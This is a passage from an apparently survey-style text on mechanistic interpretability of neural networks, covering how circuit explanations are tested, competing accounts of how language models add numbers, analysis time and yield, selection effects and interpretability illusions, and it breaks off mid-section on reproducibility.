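Palumbo and colleagues therefore proposed four formal conditions, which they call axioms, and applied them to a two-layer transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". The model must determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. It was right 99.76% of the time on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables.

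Their explanation is a three-step program:

1. The first layer reads the formula clause by clause and stores each clause at the position of its second variable.
2. Neurons in the second layer check the formula against assignments. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, and 34 neurons matter. Most of them respond to several assignments.
3. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model answers "satisfiable".

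The second step has two versions. In the simple one, a neuron is active whenever at least one assignment on its list works. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron, because some assignments lower a neuron's activation.

Testing the program requires two translations, one from activations to the program's values and one back. The analyst can then compare the program's intermediate values with the network's, or insert the program's values into the network and check the final answer. Each test can either run the program from the start or check one step alone. The table gives the upper limits of 95% confidence intervals for the error rates at the second step.

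| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Program run from the start: do its values match the network's? | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Second step alone: do its values match? | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| First two steps replaced: does the network's answer change? | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Second step replaced: does the answer change? | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists preserve the final answer better, even though they describe the neurons less accurately, so an analyst who checked only final answers would have preferred the less accurate description. Many errors probably don't affect the result of the third step, because one wrong neuron doesn't matter if another correctly signals that the formula is satisfiable.

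Running the program from the start matters because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on half of them, even though each step looks accurate when tested alone.

The scores also depend on the translations. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set it to 2 when they inserted the program's values. Without this amplification, the answer changed on up to 13.5% of formulas with the simple lists and 24.9% with the trees. They had a similar problem with an earlier explanation of a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). The explanation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate values with the same later effects as equal. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the second step failed on every input.

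### Proofs of accuracy

These error rates all come from samples. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used explanations to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. Their transformers output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, checking every input takes about 16.8 million runs. An analyst who knows that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it can prove from the weights that the model is correct on many of these inputs, without running each one.

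The length of the proof and the strength of the bound together measure how good the explanation is. A brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. A short proof has to rely on structure in the weights, and if the explanation misdescribes that structure, the guaranteed accuracy drops. The theorem can't be wrong, but a weak bound may mean either that the explanation is incomplete or that the proof is too pessimistic. Small irregularities in the weights caused much of the difficulty, because a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model's behaviour.

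### Two-number addition in three forms

Researchers have described how language models complete prompts such as "36+59=" in several of these forms. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a mathematical procedure. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number $a$ by its size and its position on four circles:

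$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

A line combined with a circle forms a helix. The circle with $T=10$ is like a clock face with ten digits, 36 degrees apart. In the sum 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or the digit 5. On the circle with $T=100$, adding the angles for 36 and 59 gives the position of 95.

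In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test the first part, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched a fitted helix with nine parameters into a run on a different sum. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. They could not isolate the operation that builds the sum's helix, but they suspect that the MLPs use identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$.

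Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explain arithmetic in some of the same models differently, as a collection of heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they plotted the activity of individual neurons against the two numbers in a problem. On "226−68=", for example, one neuron in Llama-3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for the model to do arithmetic, and an automated procedure matched 91% of them to at least one rule. The rules have no order, and each adds a little to the right answer, as in the greater-than circuit.

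When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covered, and by less on other problems. We would expect this if the model used a collection of heuristics, because other rules would still support the right answer.

The third description is an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku for "36+59=". One route estimates that the sum is near 92. In the other, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a lookup table and activates features for sums ending in 5. Together the two routes give 95. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the routes are separate.

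### Where the addition accounts conflict

Some explanations differ only in their level of description. Suppose a neuron's input rises and falls once as the sum's last digit goes from 0 to 9. The neuron's activation function cuts off the low part, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in, say, 4, 5 or 6. One analyst can describe this as a wave with period 10 and another as a rule about the last digit, and both are right. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled neurons' inputs in GPT-J with such waves and recovered about 75% of the real neurons' performance.

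The lookup-table account is also compatible with waves, because its routes combine a rough size with an exact last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar division, in which MLP layers mainly use slow waves to approximate the answer's size and attention layers mainly use fast waves to compute properties such as whether the answer is even.

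The accounts differ in what they cover. Haiku has features for sums that start with particular digits, which waves with the four periods can't fully describe. The helix did worse than a general nine-dimensional fit on three of five other tasks, including division by 5. The heuristics cover subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition, but about 45% of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation.

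Algorithmic explanations also differ in how precisely they predict errors. When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The helix account helps explain this, because the model's scores for possible answers repeat with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. Kantamneni and Tegmark also considered failed carrying, but rejected it because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

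Nikankin and colleagues explained errors in Llama-3-8B by the strength of the rules. In the problems the model got wrong, the rules gave the right answer less total support, even though slightly more rules applied on average. This explains why the model is uncertain, but predicting which wrong number it will output requires the exact weights.

The main unresolved question is how the model combines the two numbers. In the first MLP layer that receives both, a neuron's input is roughly $u(a)+v(b)$, one term for each number. Such a neuron can't detect "the sum is 5" for all pairs, because

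$$[u(1)+v(4)]+[u(2)+v(3)]=[u(1)+v(3)]+[u(2)+v(4)].$$

If the neuron is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so an intermediate step is necessary. In Haiku's graph, the lookup-table features provide this step. In the helix account, it is the operation that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

An analyst could test whether one operation covers all pairs by moving $a$ one digit around the $T=10$ circle and checking whether the answer's last digit always increases by one. A set of separate rules would be more likely to fail on some pairs. The result could differ between models, since the helix for the sum explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's different type of MLP supports additional methods.

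GPT-J probably does not add numbers only by adding their positions on a number line, because small errors in those positions would make most answers wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that matched the model's number representations almost perfectly ($R^2=0.997$), but adding along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right.

### Two readings of group multiplication

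Differences between models don't explain every disagreement between analysts. Analysts have proposed different algorithms for small networks trained on the same task, group multiplication. A group is a set of operations that can follow one another and be undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

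Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Each rearrangement $a$ has a matrix $\rho(a)$, and the network scores a possible answer $c$ by the trace

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the product of $a$ and $b$.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) concluded instead that neurons sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements by where they send the first card gives five classes of 24. If $b$ sends the first card to place 3 and $a$ sends the card at place 3 to place 5, then applying $b$ followed by $a$ sends the first card to place 5. Enough facts like this determine the entire combined rearrangement.

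The two readings are hard to separate because much of the evidence supports both. The function that indicates whether a rearrangement sends the first card to place 5 is constant on each coset. After subtracting its average, it also lies in the space of functions given by one set of four-by-four matrices. Weights concentrated in that space therefore fit both readings.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked more closely at how the weights are arranged and found that the neurons use a finite set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. Each vector in such a set corresponds to a coset, which explains why both earlier teams found the patterns they did.

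They then turned their account into a compact proof. For 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% and ran about three times as fast as checking every input. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone, which identified real patterns but not enough of the computation to establish that the networks would answer correctly. For the remaining networks, the new account may be incomplete or the proof too loose.

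### The argument that explanations are not unique

The group-multiplication dispute ended with a more detailed account that connected the two readings. Méloux and colleagues argue that this can't be taken for granted, because the usual tests may allow many explanations that conflict. Their argument has four premises:

1. Analysts fix what they want to explain, here one behaviour of one trained network, and how they will test it.
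2. Two explanations of this behaviour conflict if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.
3. In networks small enough to search, many conflicting explanations pass the tests perfectly.
4. Nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks.

So passing the tests doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one. There is more evidence for the third premise than the 85 XOR circuits and their many readings. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the same network for places that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms.

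One reply is that the tests were limited. XOR has only four basic inputs, so an analyst can't check an explanation on unfamiliar ones, as researchers did with long lists of brackets. Stricter tests could also require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues favour this kind of requirement and the use of several independent tests. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

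Another reply is that some of the explanations don't really conflict. A network with backup components may compute the same thing in two places, in which case both locations are correct. Some different readings of a neuron may also reflect only the analyst's choice of cut-off. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 1 when both are. The same activations can be read as "or" with a cut-off of 0.2 and as "and" with a cut-off of 0.7. Some conflicts remain, however, because different readings can still lead to different algorithms for the whole network.

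The weakest step in the argument is extrapolating from small networks to large ones. Language models learn many tasks at once, and training even the small networks on several tasks reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. However, they did not count the algorithms that those circuits could implement.

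Finally, one could accept the conclusion but argue that it doesn't matter, because an explanation could be good enough if it lets people predict and control a model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This argument works only as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions in the cases people care about, and matching and counting make different predictions as soon as the distance changes.

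## Reported researcher time and how often analysis yields insight

Explanations also differ in how long they take to produce. Researchers have published few figures on this, some covering only the time spent reading a graph and others covering a whole project.

| Reported time | What it covers | Who did the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | spotting key mechanisms in one attribution graph | trained analysts | Lindsey and colleagues |
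| 1–2 hours | getting the overall picture from one graph, before follow-up tests | trained analysts | Lindsey and colleagues |
| About 2 hours | reading the graph for one prompt | an experienced circuit tracer | Birardi and Paulo, second-hand |
| A few hours | understanding the circuit for a prompt of tens of words | Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic, March 2025 |
| Several days | annotating the Dallas graph by hand | the developer of probe prompting, on an early attempt | the developer's own account |
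| About one researcher-day | explaining one circuit in a weight-sparse model | OpenAI's researchers | Gao and colleagues |
| One weekend | running ACDC on gendered pronouns and partly explaining the result | hackathon participants | Mathwin and Corlouer |

### One to two hours for an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of one to two hours applies to "a trained eye" and to cases in which the method works, and they add that follow-up validation can take more time. Patel and colleagues cite them for a slightly different claim, that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. But seeing the overall picture takes less work than annotating everything, and the people who annotated the 15 graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison had left most features ungrouped.

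The estimate of about two hours may not be independent evidence. Birardi and Paulo repeat it from an earlier publication, and a previous account of their method took it from a Neuronpedia video. Neuronpedia's video series on attribution graphs accompanies the multi-laboratory review by Lindsey and colleagues, so the estimate may come from some of the same people. Anthropic's "few hours" is longer, perhaps because it includes some testing, but the company didn't specify.

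None of these estimates seems to include the time spent learning the method. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their graph viewer is fairly complex and takes some time to master. The developer of probe prompting spent several days annotating printouts of feature activations for the Dallas graph by hand. By the end, the developer had the idea of testing features on new prompts, so those days were spent finding a better method as well as labelling one graph.

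Total analysis time also depends on how many output tokens are studied, because an attribution graph usually explains only one. The study of the rhyming couplet, for example, needed one graph for "rabbit" and another for "like". At one to two hours per graph, reading a graph for every token of a 200-token answer would take 200 to 400 hours. Analysts therefore choose the few tokens that seem to matter, which requires some idea of where the interesting computation happens.

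Lindsey and colleagues argue that graphs still save a lot of time compared with starting from scratch. Without a graph, an analyst has to guess a mechanism and build a test for it, so the total time is roughly the number of guesses times the time each test takes. A graph helps most when the mechanism is hard to guess. The argument is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' experience and not on a timed comparison. The multi-laboratory review by Lindsey and colleagues lists as future work measuring how long it takes, with different tools, to get from first observing a new behaviour to finding and validating the correct hypothesis.

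### Time spent on component circuits

For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes the human effort only as taking "substantial time" and involving several researchers, which is too vague to convert into hours. The description also covers whole projects, in which people often had to design the task, find the circuit and invent new methods as well as explain the components.

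The weekend hackathon on gendered pronouns and the researcher-day spent on each weight-sparse circuit give a better idea of how long manual analysis takes. The hackathon produced only a partial explanation, and Gao and colleagues had picked small circuits for tasks that looked simple. A day is therefore closer to the minimum than to the typical time needed to explain a behaviour, and the same work on an ordinary model would probably take longer.

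Localization is no longer the slow part, since ACDC took only eight minutes on the IOI circuit.

Researchers have measured the work of AI agents in tool calls and money instead of hours. The agent in *Pitfalls* made 6,382 tool calls in total. At its average of 14.2 calls per component, one pass takes about 256 calls for the 18 heads of its IOI circuit and about 909 for the 64 heads of the box-tracking circuit. HyVE cost less than $2 per circuit with the commercial models, excluding the time a person needs to find and correct its errors.

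### What "about a quarter" counts

The yield is the share of attempted analyses that gave the analyst a satisfying explanation. The best-known figure is from Lindsey and colleagues, whose graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call this share difficult to quantify precisely. They give the figure without a count of prompts or a criterion for "satisfying", so another team could arrive at a different share from the same graphs.

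A success in this sense is also far from a complete explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say they learned something interesting in the cases they highlight, but estimate that even there they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They tried to run validation experiments only after choosing a case, so the quarter counted as successes may include explanations that nobody had tested yet.

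Analysis fails much more often on some kinds of prompt than on others, because of the frozen attention, error nodes and inactive features described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which their graphs were "essentially useless" because they did not explain attention. The multi-laboratory review by Lindsey and colleagues reports that error nodes block the important circuits in many cases. Long prompts are also harder to analyze because they produce larger graphs.

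The yield therefore depends on which prompts an analyst tries. Suppose attention decides the answer on 60% of prompts and analysis fails on all of them, but succeeds on 60% of the rest. The overall yield is then 24%, close to the reported quarter, but an analyst who could recognize and skip the attention-driven prompts would have a yield of 60%. The reported figure also predates the extension that traces attention scores to pairs of features, which should help with some of these failures.

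Rates for narrower tasks don't measure how often a graph reveals an unknown step. For example, Patel and colleagues' 97% success rate on capital-city prompts is the rate at which their pipeline finds a known step.

### Hours per insight

If every graph takes two hours and one in four gives a satisfying insight, an analyst spends eight hours per insight before any follow-up tests. With a yield of 20% it would be ten hours, and with 30% just under seven.

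This calculation assumes that failures take as long as successes, which nobody has reported. The estimate of one to two hours applies only when the method works. If $p$ is the yield, $t_s$ the time spent on a successful graph and $t_f$ the time spent on an unsuccessful one, the expected time per insight is

$$t_s+\frac{1-p}{p}\,t_f.$$

With a yield of one quarter, there are three failures for each success, so the total is $t_s+3t_f$. The result depends mostly on how soon the analyst gives up. Here a successful graph takes two hours:

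| Time before abandoning a failed graph | Hours per insight, before tests |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.5 |
| 1 hour | 5 |
| 2 hours | 8 |
| 4 hours | 14 |

Some failures may realistically take only ten minutes to recognize. If the graph for a multiple-choice question contains little more than an edge from the right option to the answer, a trained analyst can see that quickly. Other graphs have hundreds of plausible features, and it may take hours to find out that they don't provide an explanation. An analyst who always stops after ten minutes would miss mechanisms that take longer to find, which would lower the yield.

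Testing then adds an unknown amount of time. To replace Texas with California in the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues first repeated the whole analysis on a prompt about Oakland, so even one swap required a second graph. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention over different ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect.

Some accounts will fail these tests. If the eight hours produce an untested account, testing takes another two, and four out of five accounts pass, then each confirmed insight takes an average of $(8+2)/0.8=12.5$ hours. The two hours and the pass rate are invented because neither figure is available.

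It takes eight hours of reading graphs, on average, to get an insight into one prompt. Gao and colleagues spent a similar amount of time, one researcher-day, on each sparse circuit, but got an account of a whole task, in a small model that OpenAI had trained to be easier to interpret.

### A search through 1,000 graphs

Patel and colleagues tried to avoid reading most graphs by hand. They collected 1,000 snippets of one or two sentences from Wikipedia, filtering out cases where the next token was easy to predict or was a common function word. Their pipeline annotated Gemma-2-2B's graphs for these snippets, keeping roughly the 40 to 80 most influential nodes in each. GPT-5.4 then rated how interesting each graph was on several criteria. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs, reviewed them by hand and found two interesting.

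In one of the two, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common kind of river name, so the features might also reflect an association with the phrase the model was about to write. The same ambiguity arose with "rabbit" in the study of couplets, and researchers had to intervene on the planned word to resolve it.

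The other prompt was about a film that won "the Academy Award for Best", which the model completed with "Animated". The graph had a separate supernode for each of several award categories, and Patel and colleagues interpret this as the model promoting several continuations in parallel. That reading is reasonable but less surprising, because the model's most likely next words were all award categories, so some features had to promote each of them.

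It is tempting to compare these results with Anthropic's quarter. Two out of ten is 20%, which looks similar, and two out of 1,000 is 0.2%, which looks far worse. Neither is a yield in Anthropic's sense:

| | Anthropic's estimate | The automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma-2-2B |
| Prompts | ones the researchers chose to study | filtered Wikipedia snippets |
| Who read the graphs | people | a language model, then people for ten of them |
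| What counted | satisfying insight into a prompt | a graph that people found interesting |

The 20% applies only to graphs that GPT-5.4 had selected as the most promising. The 0.2% figure includes the other 990 graphs as failures, although no person reviewed them. Some may contain mechanisms that the pipeline labelled badly or the judge missed. Many probably show only what Lindsey and colleagues call "boring" circuits, such as features that simply represent the presence of numbers in a prompt. Even a perfect annotation of such a graph would give little insight.

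Reviewing a random sample of the rejected graphs would help distinguish these possibilities. If a person reviewed 100 of the 990 and found nothing interesting, the share of interesting graphs among the rejects would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. That would still allow for nearly 30 missed graphs. At ten minutes per graph, the review would take about 17 hours.

### What changes when annotation costs cents

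The pipeline costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for a denser one with around 585 features. Annotating all 1,000 Wikipedia graphs at 5 cents each would cost about $50, which works out to $25 per interesting graph, since two were interesting. This excludes the cost of rating the graphs with GPT-5.4 and the researchers' time.

The pipeline helps most by letting an analyst compare more prompts. At one to two hours each, the 100 graphs about capitals would take a person 100 to 200 hours, but the pipeline can annotate them for about $5. A single graph traces the model's execution on only one prompt, so having many graphs of the same behaviour helps in finding a general algorithm. By the time of the multi-laboratory review by Lindsey and colleagues, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. One person would need about seven working years to read them all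 at two hours each, while automatic annotation would cost between $350 and $4,200.

Lower annotation costs don't remove the causes of failure, because a language model can't label a feature that the transcoder never learned or explain an attention pattern that the graph treats as fixed. If the yield stays at one in four and a person needs ten minutes to review each annotated graph, the human time per insight falls from eight hours to 40 minutes. But this works only if the reviewer can trust the labels. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 458 features in the Dallas annotation by Birardi and Paulo would take nearly four hours, longer than reading the graph by hand. A reviewer would therefore have to check a sample or only the features on the main paths.

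Building the tools also takes resources. Ameisen and colleagues report that training a cross-layer transcoder requires a significant up-front effort, though they can use it for all the graphs they later make. According to the multi-laboratory review by Lindsey and colleagues, storing the activations of every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens takes over 130 terabytes. Most researchers instead keep a smaller buffer and refill it during training. Other analysts can skip this training by using published transcoders, but only for the models those transcoders cover.

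Once annotation is fast, testing probably takes the most time per insight. Two hours of tests would be a fifth of a ten-hour manual analysis, but three quarters of the 2 hours and 40 minutes needed with automatic annotation and a quick review. Software can also run many of the tests, as it did for Birardi and Paulo's roughly 45,000 swaps. They could automate the swaps because every question had a known answer and the same two steps. For the "North Fork" graph, a person or an agent would first have to work out which intervention could distinguish planning from association, and what result to expect under each.

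## Selection effects and unreported failures

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their analysis gave insight into about a quarter of their prompts, and few other circuit studies give even a rough count of failures. A selection effect arises when the cases that reach readers differ systematically from the cases that researchers tried. In circuit analysis, selection can start long before publication, because analysts also choose the behaviour, the prompts, the components and the hypothesis.

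### Where selection enters

Analysts tend to pick behaviours that look tractable. Heimersheim and Janiak found the docstring task by scanning Python code for text that a four-layer model predicted much better than a three-layer one. The difference later looked like a coincidence, since three-layer models with MLP layers did the task without trouble. Lieberum and colleagues chose topics on which Chinchilla did well, assuming this would make the circuit easier to find. These are sensible places to start, but success there is weak evidence of how well the same methods would work on a behaviour picked at random.

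The wording of the prompts narrows the result further. Lieberum and colleagues ended every prompt with an open bracket so that Chinchilla would put its probability on one letter token instead of splitting it among several nearly identical ones. The docstring circuit describes only one of the model's algorithms, studied on altered prompts that look odd as Python documentation.

Analysts then choose which components to explain. Patching head 2.2 improved the docstring model's performance. This reminded Heimersheim and Janiak of the negative heads in the IOI circuit, but they left head 2.2 for later work. Lieberum and colleagues likewise focused on the correct letter heads.

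Analysts often choose a hypothesis after looking at the data. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, switched from an improvisation hypothesis to a planning one after seeing the graph for Haiku's couplet. This is fine as long as analysts don't count the data that suggested a hypothesis as a test of it. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, calls explanations formed after the results "postdictions" and warns that presenting them as predictions inflates false positives. The interventions on the couplet did test the planning hypothesis, because the team ran them after forming it.

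Finally, researchers choose what to publish. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) raises a similar concern about interpretability in general, where many findings rest on small sets of examples or qualitative judgements.

### What a record of successes can hide

Suppose researchers attempt 100 explanations, 25 succeed, and they publish only those 25. Readers see a 100% success rate, and they would see the same rate if the researchers had needed 1,000 attempts to get those 25.

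This assumes that every published explanation is right, but some wrong hypotheses will pass a weak test. Let $\pi$ be the share of hypotheses that are correct, $s$ the chance that a correct one passes the test, and $f$ the chance that a wrong one passes. If researchers publish everything that passes, the share of published explanations that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table uses invented rates, with 25 correct hypotheses out of 100, all of which pass.

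| Chance that a wrong hypothesis passes | Published | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| 20% | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| 40% | 55 | 30 | 55% |

If a wrong hypothesis has a 20% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 4% chance of passing both, and requiring the second test cuts the share of passing explanations that are wrong from 38% to 11%. The improvement would be smaller with two patching experiments on the same sentence template, because they are far from independent.

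Testing several hypotheses raises the chance that a wrong one passes. If an analyst tests five wrong hypotheses about one behaviour, each with an independent 20% chance of passing, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes.

### One neuron with three meanings

The real value of $f$ is unknown, but researchers have documented convincing readings that turned out to be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, an early Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a bag. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear label for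 the neuron that failed on the other two.

The annotators also judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly drawn. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the randomly drawn sets. But they also both found a pattern in 82% of the top-ranked sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern in the top-ranked sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

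Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other, and each dataset occupies its own region. The annotators also contributed. One found a pattern in 56% of the directions, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per direction.

Some directions tracked the same word across all four datasets in the study, so not every interpretation was an illusion. The experiments covered only whole-sentence representations, mostly from BERT's last layer. Features trained to be interpretable may do better, although Haiku's addition features show that text examples can mislead for such features too.

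*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to other methods. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found brain regions that predicted social emotions in a dead salmon. Probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

### A patch that creates its own route

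To find where a model stores a piece of information, analysts sometimes patch a single direction within a component's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as intended by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use, which can mislead analysts about where the information is stored.

Their toy network copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

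$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3=x.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, and an analyst patches in the activation from a run with input 5, but only along the direction $(1,1,0)$. This leaves $h_3$ unchanged. The hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$.

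The difference in $h_1$ between the two runs pushed $h_2$ away from zero, which never happens on a normal input. Patching $h_3$ would have given the same output, so the analyst might wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along $(1,1,0)$.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the IOI task. MLP 8 sits between the last S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and the original study had found no significant role for it. Makelov's team trained a direction in this layer so that patching it would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. In the table, a 100% drop means the model no longer favours either name on average.

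| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part that MLP 8's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

One direction in MLP 8 had a large effect, although the whole layer had almost none. Removing the part of that direction that can't influence later layers eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream held up in further experiments.

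In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of the training method, reject the word "illusion". They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure. A drop of about 50% in logit difference can leave the answer unchanged, for instance when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that circuits often have several components contributing to one signal, and that three with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer.

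Wu and colleagues also criticize a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and didn't test it on others. The criticism is fair, because a direction trained that way could learn to produce one particular answer.

Their objection to the toy example is weaker. They calculate that even $h_3$, the correct direction, would fail the check in the table's third row because it keeps only 20% of its effect. That calculation assumes the analyst doesn't rescale what remains of the direction to unit length, but Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires rescaling. With rescaling, both $h_3$ and the misleading direction keep their full effect, because they reduce to the same direction in a network with a single output, so the toy network can't show whether the check works.

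The two teams' measurements on GPT-2 Small nearly agree. Both found information about the names' positions in the residual stream after layer 8, but almost none in MLP 8. Whatever the remaining effect is called, an analyst who finds a promising direction should check whether the whole component matters, then test the direction on examples that weren't used to train it.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

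Shi and colleagues, who got mixed results when they tested the docstring circuit, ran the same three tests (equivalence, independence and minimality) on five other circuits. The two circuits from models compiled from known programs passed all three. An induction circuit in a small model passed the independence and minimality tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2 Small, failed all three.

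Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. However, both circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the full model, so their performance was not due to luck.

These tests are strict, and failing them doesn't refute the explanations. Wang and colleagues had found that all 26 heads in the IOI circuit were needed, but some of the edges between them could still be redundant. The tests also evaluate the list of edges, not what each head does.

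Passing the equivalence or independence test isn't conclusive either. A circuit passes when Shi and colleagues find no significant difference or dependence, but they didn't measure how often the tests miss a real one. Knockout results can also be misleading. When activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts, knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the complete model.

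### Rerunning the code

A paper can also describe an experiment that its code doesn't carry out. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation agent on Claude Code to read a project's report, run its code and fill in a checklist, and applied it to 30 interpretability projects. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results.

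These figures come from 30 projects, 20 of them produced by AI agents, and are not failure rates for published research. Ten of the agent projects were replications of known results such as the IOI circuit. People produced the other ten projects, none of which was among the circuit studies described in earlier sections. The bar for a failure was also low, since one failed item in one of three evaluation runs was enough. The checklist even penalized redundant code, an item on which the agent and human reviewers mostly disagreed. The human projects passed 78.9% of the individual checks, and the two groups of agent projects passed 75.0% and 75.7%.

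Some of the individual failures were serious:

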